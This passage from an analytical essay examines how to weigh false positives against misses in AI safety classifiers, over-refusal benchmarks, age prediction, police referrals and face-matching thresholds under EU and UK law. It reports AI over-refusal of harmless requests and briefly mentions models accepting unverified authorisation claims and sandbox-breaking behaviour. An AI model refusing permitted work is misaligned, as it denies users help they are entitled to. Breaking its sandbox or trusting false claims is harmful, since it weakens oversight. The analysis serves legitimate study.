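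Rerouting reduces the harm of a false positive, because a student who asks about cell division still gets a good answer. As with the school alerts, a milder response justifies a lower threshold. Suppose helping an attacker does 1,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless user does 10, and giving that user a weaker answer does 1. Rerouting instead of refusing then lowers the threshold from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent. But the weaker model may still give an attacker some help, so rerouting a harmful request is less effective than refusing it. Rerouting also gives little help to a researcher whose problem only the stronger model can solve.

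Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch and gave its reasons in August. The possible harm was catastrophic, and the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. Compared with that alternative, biologists lost little, since they could still use the older models and would have had to wait for the new one anyway. They did fall behind people in other fields, who got the better model straight away.

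The company describes a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks as a precaution, though they are very likely harmless. In August it rewrote its classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, made new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, so the stronger model remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

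Such a drop could occur because the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, or because Anthropic moved the boundary and accepted more misses. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dual-use requests, and the company also says that the classifier makes finer distinctions. It checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the update. Outsiders can therefore see how the update helped harmless users, but not whether or how much it reduced safety.

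In September the company moved in the other direction for cybersecurity. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable. The formula implies the same change, since a more capable model makes each miss more harmful. Even so, the company expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch because it had also improved the classifiers, which caught essentially every harmful example in the company's own test.

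Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the blocks in September came from an imperfect classifier and did not improve safety.

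Users can complain about these blocks because they can see them. Anthropic originally planned a hidden safeguard that would have made Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced language models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic then reversed the decision, and flagged requests now visibly go to the weaker model. Hidden false positives are worse for users, who may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, and for developers, who lose the complaints that would help them find their errors.

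### Benchmarks of needless refusal

When a model refuses a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains a violent word. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless requests like this one.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and found rates from 0.26 to 40.7 percent. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Across the 21 models, a model's over-refusal rate had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful requests.

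Each developer still faces a trade-off, but this comparison can hide it because the models differ in quality and each has its own ROC curve. The comparison does show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety, since a model that refuses 40 percent of harmless prompts may still comply with many harmful ones.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests* used public refusal benchmarks with 5,914 prompts externally labeled as harmless. It counted a response as a refusal only when two AI judges agreed that it was one.

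| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 354 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 394 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 568 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 774 | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 24% |

Benchmark designers choose prompts that look harmful, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience. The rates also depend on the labels. If a question about poisons is labeled harmless in a benchmark but a company's rules classify it as harmful, a refusal that follows those rules is scored as an error.

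Tests of a model alone can also miss requests blocked by the classifiers around it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 itself very rarely refused harmless requests in areas such as its usage policy and user wellbeing. A reader of that result alone would not have expected the classifiers to block nearly all requests about biology.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured refusals by asking models to screen 844 biological sequences, some of which were toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 76 and 7 percent. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, but the difference on harmless sequences is far outside it, so Opus 4.8 looks like the better choice for almost any weighting of the two rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence.

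Evaluators must also choose how to score those refusals. Counting each refusal as a detected hazard raises the measured detection rate about tenfold compared with leaving refusals out. *BioFirewall* warns that a refusal doesn't establish that the model recognised a toxin. This may not matter to a company that only wants to avoid helping with harmful requests, but a laboratory that wants to know which sequences are dangerous learns little from a refusal.

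### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that this is the only difference between the two. A penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission, may therefore get a full answer from Mythos to a request that Fable would pass to Opus 4.8.

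The probability that a request is harmful depends on who is asking. Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask how to grow a certain virus means harm, compared with one in 100,000 people at vetted laboratories (invented figures). If a company considers helping an attacker 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless user, it should block requests when the probability of harm is above about 0.01 percent. It should then block the public, at 0.1 percent, and answer the laboratories, at 0.001 percent, while weighing the errors in the same way for both groups.

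A second reason for treating the groups differently does involve the weighting. A block may delay a curious reader by a few minutes but a vaccine team by several weeks, so the threshold for blocking the team should be higher, even if the team were just as likely to include an attacker.

Richard Jeffrey wanted a doctor and a vet to choose their own standards for the same vaccine. Letting users choose the threshold doesn't work for a language model, because the people an attack would kill aren't the ones making the request. A user who set the threshold would be harmed by false positives but hardly at all by misses, and an attacker would turn the safeguard off.

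The tiers can differ by subject. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its security partners, and planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists. The tiers can also depend on the task. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. The product's narrow purpose partly replaces the vetting used elsewhere.

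Vetting users is also a form of classification, and it produces errors. A retired virologist or a self-taught security researcher may be harmless but struggle to prove it, while an employee of an approved company may be dangerous. Still, checking people outside the conversation is safer than relying on what they type. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, the model was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

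Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, comparing their scores also shows how much the safeguards lower performance. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work through typed commands. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because the cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

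### Safe completions and age prediction

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced an alternative to yes-or-no refusals with its GPT-5 model in August 2025. It had previously trained models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. The new training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), is based on the model's answer instead. It penalizes answers that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious breaches. It rewards answers within the rules for being helpful, which can include explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

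When asked about a dangerous virus, such a model might explain how the virus spreads and how vaccines work but leave out laboratory methods. This makes both kinds of mistake less serious, because a harmless student still gets most of what they wanted and an attacker gets little of practical use. OpenAI reported that the method made its models more helpful and their remaining safety failures less severe.

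The size of the penalties relative to the reward for helpfulness is still a weighting, and it affects how much detail the model gives. Partial answers can also be harder than refusals to recognise as mistakes. The competing-rewards paper grades refusals from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a complete refusal), and gives a 2 to answers that hedge or omit key details. A toxicologist who gets a flat refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a vague answer may not realise that the model left anything out.

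OpenAI faces similar uncertainty about the ages of ChatGPT users. ChatGPT has a setting for people under 18 that limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 setting. Adults wrongly given this setting can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

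The policy treats exposing a teenager to adult content as worse than restricting an adult, but the word "unsure" leaves open how much worse. If exposing a teenager is nine times as bad, the system should restrict any user whose chance of being under 18 exceeds 10 percent. Given 1,000 users who each have a 20 percent chance of being under 18, it would restrict all of them, protecting about 200 teenagers and restricting about 800 adults.

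Letting people prove their age makes those 800 mistakes less harmful, although adults have to give up some privacy to do it. It also corrects only the errors that restrict adults. An adult wrongly treated as a teenager has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old with adult access may be happy with the mistake. If the company adjusted the system according to complaints alone, it would gradually give more teenagers adult access.

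### When to tell the police

A company can also report a user to the police, which can do far more harm than a refusal if the suspicion is wrong. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers examine conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others. It said it might inform the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

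On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June because of conversations about gun violence, and that employees had debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided the case did not meet its standard for referral to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk.

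The evidence was therefore strong enough for a ban but not for a call to the police. Separate standards make sense, just as a school may search a student's bag on weaker evidence than it would need to send armed officers to the student. The dispute is over how far apart the two standards should be.

Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider the risk imminent. OpenAI said that it would have referred the account under the new criteria.

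One terrible miss shows that the old standard could leave a dangerous person unreported, but not how many false alarms a looser standard would produce. Suppose that one in 1,000 people whom the company bans for violent conversations would later attack someone. Referring all of them would give the police one useful warning and 999 false alarms, many about people writing fiction or describing feelings they would never act on. Preventing a mass shooting could justify 999 careful enquiries. The referrals would be much harder to justify if they led to armed visits like the one at Kenwood, or if people in distress stopped talking about violent thoughts for fear of the police.

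A warning also helps only if police can act on it. Canadian police said they had already visited the Tumbler Ridge shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, so a referral might not have prevented the attack.

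## Who should decide how errors are weighed

OpenAI decided not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter under a standard it had written itself. British police forces complained about a higher face-matching threshold in 2024 and soon returned to the old one. In both cases, the organisations that ran the system decided how to weigh its errors, and the people who would suffer from those errors had no say.

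There are five obvious candidates to decide how errors are weighed, and they differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and whom they answer to.

| | Knows most about | May lean because of | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Error rates at each threshold | Sales and publicity | Customers, investors, courts |
| Organisation that deploys the system | Local base rates, and what follows an alert | Its workload and targets | Its board or owners, courts |
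| Professional who uses it | The case at hand | Fear of blame | Employer, professional body, courts |
| People exposed to its errors | What the errors are like | Exposure to one error more than the other | Nobody |
| Legislators and regulators | Competing public interests | Elections and lobbying | Voters, courts |

### Developers and the organisations that use their systems

Developers usually know the most about how a system fails. Anthropic's paid testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get past its classifiers, a test few customers could afford to repeat. Some errors also harm people who are neither customers nor users, such as the victims of an attack, and the developer may be the only one able to prevent that harm.

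Heather Douglas's account of responsibility supports giving developers part of the decision about how errors are weighed. She argues that scientists have the same moral duties as everyone else. Someone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk with other people is reckless, and someone who overlooks a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is negligent. By this standard, an engineer who leaves a pedestrian detector's threshold at 0.5 out of habit is negligent, even if nobody asked the engineer to think about collisions. Douglas adds that scientists could let someone else weigh the errors, but that person would need authority over choices throughout the research, and she expects few scientists to want that.

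A developer's duty to think about errors does not give it the right to the final say on how they are weighed. A developer that supplies one model to a mountain rescue team and a biologist can't choose a threshold that suits both. Its commercial interests may also distort how it weighs errors, in a direction that is hard to predict. A language model company has a reason to set a high threshold for refusing requests, because wrongful refusals lose it customers and it may never hear about most of its misses. But a single attack traced to its model could ruin it, which favours a low threshold.

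The organisation that deploys the system decides what happens after an alert. The right threshold depends on that response, so there is a good case for having the organisation choose the threshold too. A school district that starts sending alerts straight to the police should raise its threshold at the same time, and only the district is sure to know about the change.

The organisation that sets the threshold often gets the benefits while other people suffer the harm. For example, a police force gets the credit for an arrest, but a false match harms a stranger who looks like the suspect. A public body answers to elected officials, but they can hold it to account only if they know the threshold and the error rates.

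### Professionals and the people exposed to errors

A doctor can take into account things that a classifier can't, such as how frail a patient is or whether anyone at home could call an ambulance. Doctors also have professional duties to the patient and can lose their licence for breaching them. They are therefore good candidates to decide how errors are weighed when there is time to consider each case. A driver with one second to react is a much worse candidate, as the Tempe crash showed.

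Professionals weigh errors differently, so a patient's treatment may depend on who is on duty. They may also weigh the risk to themselves. A school principal who ignores an alert about a real gun will probably lose the job. But a principal who calls the police about a crisp packet can say that it was better to be safe, even though the student who is handcuffed bears most of the harm.

Katie Steele doubts that experts can avoid weighing errors by advising officials and leaving the decisions to them. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, she accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers. Rudner assumed that scientists report their results by accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Steele generalises this assumption and concludes that advisers must make value judgments for "deep-seated pragmatic reasons".

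Radiologists have a similar problem when a form offers "probably benign" and "suspicious" and a scan falls between the two. The radiologist has to tick one box, and the choice depends on whether a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy. The hospital could add more boxes, but some scans would still fall between them. If Steele is right, letting someone else make the final decision reduces the expert's role in weighing errors but doesn't remove it.

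When both kinds of error fall on the same person, that person has the strongest claim to choose the threshold. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a man risks both a missed tumour and needless treatment. He has good reason to get the balance right, and doctors can explain the error rates to him. Two men may reasonably choose different thresholds, and neither choice harms the other man.

In most of the systems discussed so far, the two errors fall on different people, such as the victims of a crime and a stranger who looks like the suspect. Neither group can choose for the other. Many of these people don't know they are at risk, since nobody can tell in advance whose face the software will wrongly match to a burglar's.

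### Legislators and regulators

Legislators can impose a weighting of errors on everyone, and voters can remove legislators from office. Regulators usually have more technical knowledge but are less directly accountable to voters. The US standard on automatic braking shows that regulators can weigh errors in some detail.

Legislation can also be slow. Anthropic changed the balance of errors in its safeguards several times between June and November 2026, and no legislature could keep up. A law that set the threshold at a score of 0.85 would be out of date as soon as a new model produced different scores. Legislators could instead set a standard that still applies after a software update, such as a cost ratio or a maximum false positive rate, and let engineers convert it into a threshold.

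Legislators might weigh errors badly, because they may know little about the technology and hear more from companies than from the people it wrongly flags. Elections also involve many other issues, so a voter who objects to a face-matching threshold is unlikely to vote differently because of it.

### Ideal deliberation and democratic values

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Philip Kitcher tries to say which values experts should use, whoever makes the decision. He holds that good value judgments are the ones an ideal deliberation would endorse. In that deliberation, representatives of every point of view in society would learn the relevant facts, learn what the others need and why, and then try to reach a decision they could all live with.

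Kitcher's ideal deliberation differs from a vote because participants have to take one another's situations seriously. Someone who has never been stopped by the police would hear from someone who has. The weakness is that nobody can observe an ideal deliberation, so somebody has to guess what the group would decide. A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer would probably guess differently. Real citizens' panels can come closer to the ideal, but they are small, and organisers choose the experts who brief them.

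In *Democratic Values* (2021), Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists who need value judgments in their work should use the values that the public or its representatives actually hold, instead of their own. He presents this as a better basis for trust than having scientists disclose their values, since readers can't learn from a disclosure what the results would have been under other values. He also prefers it to having each member of the public look for scientists with similar values, since scientists can't share everyone's values when the public disagrees.

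Schroeder also pointed out in a 2017 article that this view can require scientists to support policies they strongly oppose. An engineer who thinks wrongful arrest is among the worst things a state can do might have to build a system using a public weighting that treats it as a minor nuisance. The engineer could resign, but if everyone with that view resigned, the remaining engineers would be those least likely to notice when the system leads to wrongful arrests.

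### Asking people for their weightings

Few people could say offhand how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, so researchers who want to find out the public's values have looked for easier questions to ask.

In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani and colleagues (2019) ask a person which of two classifiers they prefer, given the errors each one makes. Each answer limits the possible ratios between the weights of the two kinds of error, as the choice between thresholds A and B did in the camera example. The next question compares two thresholds that divide the remaining range. Each round of answers halves the range, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The researchers proved that the method still comes close to the right weighting if people sometimes answer wrongly when two options are almost equally good.

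The experiments used simulated respondents whose weightings the researchers had fixed beforehand, so they show that the procedure can recover a weighting that exists. They did not test whether real people have a stable weighting to recover.

In the WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm to decide which organisations should receive donated food from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received a donation. The researchers used the answers to build a model of each participant's priorities. When a donation arrived, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings as votes.

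Participants generally felt that their models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues report that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making these decisions. But there were few participants, and they had to decide how much each group's votes should count. They gave the largest share to the charity's staff. Before a participatory system can be used, someone therefore has to decide who participates and how much weight they get.

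*On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how consistent such answers are. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. They did so more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

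That is fairly stable for an opinion poll but awkward for a method that bases each question on the previous answer. If every answer had an independent 10 percent chance of being a reversal, only about 35 percent of people would get through ten questions without one. The actual problem is probably smaller, because people mostly waver when two options seem nearly equal, and a mistake there does little damage. Researchers can also reduce it by repeating questions or averaging over many people.

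The longest-running debate about how to weigh errors concerns criminal trials. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin later put the number at 100. If only wrong verdicts count as harms, then under the threshold formula Blackstone's ratio means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 91 percent, and Franklin's means convicting only when it is above 99 percent.

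Many Americans seem to disagree with both. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) surveyed more than 12,000 people in several national samples. A majority considered a false conviction and a false acquittal equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought the false acquittal was worse. The majority's answer implies a threshold of 50 percent, which is roughly the standard courts use in disputes about money.

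People's answers depend on how the question is asked. In a 2016 survey, the Cato Institute, an American think tank, asked whether it would be worse to have 20,000 innocent people in prison or 20,000 guilty people free. About 60 percent said it would be worse to have the innocent people in prison. Respondents who considered the two errors equally bad still had to choose one, so this result can be consistent with Garrett and Mitchell's, but a newspaper could use it to report that most of the public agrees with Blackstone.

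Garrett and Mitchell also gave people evidence from criminal cases, and those who rejected Blackstone's view were more willing to convict. Surveys of this kind therefore measure something that affects decisions, even if they can't supply an exact ratio. A designer could reasonably use them to rule out some thresholds, but shouldn't rely on them to choose between a ratio of 8 and a ratio of 12.

### When the majority gains

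Garrett and Mitchell's result is a problem for anyone who wants to weigh errors by public opinion. Few lawyers would lower the standard of proof to 50 percent because a survey supported it. The problem is worse when voters can predict which group will suffer from the errors.

Suppose a town has 96,000 people in a majority group and 4,000 in a minority. A lower face-matching threshold would solve 200 more burglaries a year, spread evenly over the town. It would also cause 100 more wrongful arrests, 90 of them in the minority. Everyone in town agrees that a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as an unsolved burglary. (All these figures are invented.)

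| Per 1,000 people | Majority | Minority | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra burglaries solved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra wrongful arrests | 0.1 | 22.5 | 1 |
| Harm from those arrests, at 10 each | 1 | 225 | 10 |
| Better off with the lower threshold? | Yes | No | No |

If people vote in their own interest, 96 percent of them will support a threshold that does five times as much harm as good by the town's own standards. This can happen even if nobody in the majority is prejudiced, so ignoring bigoted votes wouldn't prevent it. It happens because each voter counts only the errors likely to affect them.

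Asking people for a cost ratio avoids this mistake. The town would answer "ten", and an analyst who applied that ratio to the total number of errors would reject the lower threshold. Schroeder's view is therefore easier to defend if "democratic values" means how the public weighs harms in general, not how it votes on a particular threshold.

But totals can also hide an injustice. If the lower threshold solved 2,000 burglaries, the town as a whole would get 20 units of benefit and 10 of harm per 1,000 people, so the analyst would approve it. But members of the minority would get 20 units of benefit and 225 of harm per 1,000 people, and about one in 44 of them would be wrongly arrested every year.

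A common reply is to guarantee certain rights that no majority or total can override. The guarantee could be a maximum false match rate for every group, or a rule that police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. Kitcher's imagined representatives would probably demand something similar, since the minority's representatives could not live with the town's decision. Schroeder could accept it too, because democratic politics also produces laws against discrimination.

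A floor also has drawbacks. A strict limit on false matches would leave more crimes unsolved, including crimes against members of the minority. Somebody must also decide how high the floor should be, since a rule that no innocent person may ever be arrested would end all arrests. Setting the floor in general terms, before anyone has chosen a system or knows whom it will misidentify, has the advantage of making it harder for voters to work out which rule favours them. Courts can then enforce the floor for people who are too few to win a vote.

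### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that police, schools and employers use to make decisions about people.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to manage risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act doesn't address the weighing of errors any more directly than this. It doesn't specify whose view of "acceptable" counts, so in practice the provider makes the first judgment. Providers must also give deployers information about accuracy.

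The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the AI Act's main provision on deployers, requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. Deployers must therefore use any threshold the instructions fix, but can choose within a range if the instructions allow one. A provider can thus decide how much of the weighing of errors to leave to the deployer, and the Act does not specify who must set the threshold.

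*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Authorities can use the assessment to ask who will suffer from each kind of error, but it doesn't give those people a vote on how the errors are weighed.

The Act does set minimum requirements for some police searches. Officers who use face matching on recorded images to look for a particular suspect must get approval within 48 hours from a judge or another authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need this approval to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which is a common reason for running such a search. Whatever the threshold, police must not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based only on the software's output.

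Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the first group includes many systems for biometrics, education and law enforcement, and that many of the duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026.

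The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so the committees that write these standards could decide which error rates are acceptable. Only one of the standards for these systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. If later standards include error limits, unelected specialists will have made a judgment that legislators left open.

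The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also recognises that deployers can cause bias through their own actions. It extends to deployers a limited permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A police force that lowers a threshold could use this permission to check whether the extra false matches fall mainly on one group.

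The same law weighs errors more directly for one type of request to an AI system. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from offering systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. Legislators thus decided that failing to block this material is serious enough to justify a ban, but the word "sufficiently" leaves companies, and eventually courts, to decide how many failures are tolerable. The ban does not limit how many harmless images a filter may block.

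### The UK plan for police biometrics

Britain is writing rules for police face matching, and the Home Office consulted on them from December 2025 to February 2026. In its consultation paper, it said that Parliament, ministers, independent oversight bodies and the police should share "the burden of threshold setting and decision making". "Threshold" here means how serious a crime or danger must be to justify interfering with people's rights, so the passage doesn't address who should set a match threshold.

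The government responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office intends to pass a law giving the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties when they use biometric technology. A new independent body will take over and expand existing oversight roles. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the police must use independently tested technology, with checks for bias by age, sex and race. The government will consult the new body when writing a legal code of practice. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system.

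The government drew on a national survey, a public dialogue with under-represented groups, and meetings with academics, campaigners, regulators and the police. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) describes the survey, which the Home Office commissioned in January 2025. The researchers invited 9,676 people in England and Wales and received 3,920 usable responses. They invited extra people from ethnic minorities and weighted the answers to match the population.

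Overall, 64 percent of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it. From a list of possible concerns, 49 percent chose false identification and 20 percent chose bias. After a crime, 97 percent thought it at least sometimes acceptable to search police photographs for a suspect's face. Support was only 30 percent among people who did not trust the police at all, and Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose the technology.

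These answers show whether people want the police to have the technology, but not how they weigh its errors. Someone who supports it might want a threshold of 0.70 or 0.90. Respondents were given a description of a search, which mentioned a "potential match" but gave no error rates. The Home Office had consulted the National Police Chiefs' Council, among others, on the questionnaire. By then police chiefs knew about the software's bias, but the public did not. A national average also counts the groups most exposed to false matches only in proportion to their size, as in the invented town.

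Later polling suggests that people judge the technology separately from those who control it. Researchers at the University of Reading found that 63 percent of 1,107 people across the UK trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly in 2020, compared with about 55 percent in 2026. Support for using it in criminal investigations hardly changed, moving from 90 to 89 percent. According to Policing Insight, the second survey covered 1,001 people in England and Wales only, so part of the fall in trust could reflect the different area.

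A survey better suited to choosing a threshold would ask people to compare outcomes, such as 16 more correct matches against 25 more false ones, and tell them how the false matches were distributed. The dialogue with under-represented groups was a step towards the deliberation Kitcher describes, because it deliberately included people whose views a national average can hide. Such groups could discuss error rates in more depth than a 15-minute questionnaire allows.

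The government has not said in its published plans who will set the match threshold. The consultation paper suggested that the oversight body could make rules against bias, including rules on testing and on how the police operate the technology, perhaps in a code that Parliament would approve. Such a code could contain a maximum false match rate for each group, but nothing yet requires it to.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but noticed similar gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether individual applications are effective and acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. He had also seen practice differ between police forces using live facial recognition. Leaving the choice to each force could therefore make a person's risk of a false match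 depend on which town they are in.

In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) recommended putting general rules and key safeguards in an act of Parliament and the details in secondary rules that are easier to change. This would suit thresholds well, because Parliament could set minimum rights, the oversight body could translate them into limits on error rates, and engineers could find the threshold score that meets those limits for each version of the software. Police forces could still ask for a lower threshold, but they would have to persuade someone who doesn't benefit from the extra leads it would produce.

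The Home Office says that police forces can start using its replacement algorithm in 2027, and somebody will have to choose a threshold for it. The Police Reform Bill, which is expected to contain the new framework, had still not reached Parliament in mid-November 2026. If forces start using the algorithm before the new framework becomes law, the police could be choosing the threshold under much the same arrangements as in 2024.

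## How the weighting of errors can be made visible

If British police publish the threshold they choose for their new face-matching software, the public will learn very little from the number alone, because different systems can score matches on different scales. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of the force's live camera operations, lists a threshold of 0.64 for every operation from January to early September. The software behind the national database comes from a different company and uses a different scale. At a threshold of 0.70, it returned a false match in 32.6 percent of the National Physical Laboratory's searches for people who weren't in the laboratory's test database. Despite their lower threshold, the live cameras raised only one false alert in about 3,500 faces, or 0.03 percent, on a bad day in Cricklewood in August. The live watchlist was about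 a tenth of the size of the laboratory's database, which can hardly explain a rate more than 1,000 times lower.

A third company, Corsight, expresses its thresholds in whole numbers. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes tests of Corsight's software at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. Corsight's 63 is not necessarily about as strict as the Metropolitan Police's 0.64.

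### What a reader needs

To judge how an organisation has weighed errors, people outside it need to know:

- the rates of misses and false alarms at several thresholds, for each group the system affects
- which threshold is in use
- the base rate where the system operates
- the implied cost ratio
- what happens after an alert
- who chose the threshold
- why they chose it

Anyone who has the error rates, the threshold in use and the base rate can work out the implied cost ratio. Publishing the ratio saves readers that work and makes the organisation look at it before anyone else does. The organisation also has to give the reason for its choice, because nobody can infer that from the ratio.

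### Decision curves

Readers will disagree about the right cost ratio, so a useful disclosure has to serve people with different views. Doctors have a method for this called decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It gives each option a score called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of cases. t is the probability at which the reader would want to act, not the software's cut-off, so by the threshold formula it reflects how heavily the reader weighs a false positive against a false negative.

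*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the exchange rate between them is t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold probability. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10 percent. The exchange rate is then 1/9, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

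In the invented camera system, threshold A catches 90 people and raises 990 false alarms in 10,000 cases. For a reader with a t of 0.02, its net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0990 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.0070. The table gives the same calculation for other readers and options.

| Reader's t | Reader's cost ratio | Flag everything | A | B | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | **0.0090** | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0 |
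| 0.02 | 49 | −0.0102 | **0.0070** | 0.0068 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19 | −0.0421 | 0.0038 | **0.0065** | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.9800 | −0.0900 | −0.0029 | **0** |

The unit is true positives per case. When t is 0.02, A is worth as much as a system that finds 70 people in 10,000 cases with no false alarms, and B is worth as much as one that finds 68. When t is 0.05, these numbers fall to 38 for A and 65 for B.

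A decision curve plots these numbers, with t on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. Readers find their own t and look for the highest line. The lines for A and B cross at about 0.022, the cost ratio of 45 that came from comparing their error counts. A mountain rescue team to the left of that point and a biologist to the right of it can use the same chart without first agreeing about anything. (A and B are fixed settings, so their error counts are the same for every reader. For a model that outputs probabilities, analysts recount the errors at each t, treating every case that scores at least t as positive.)

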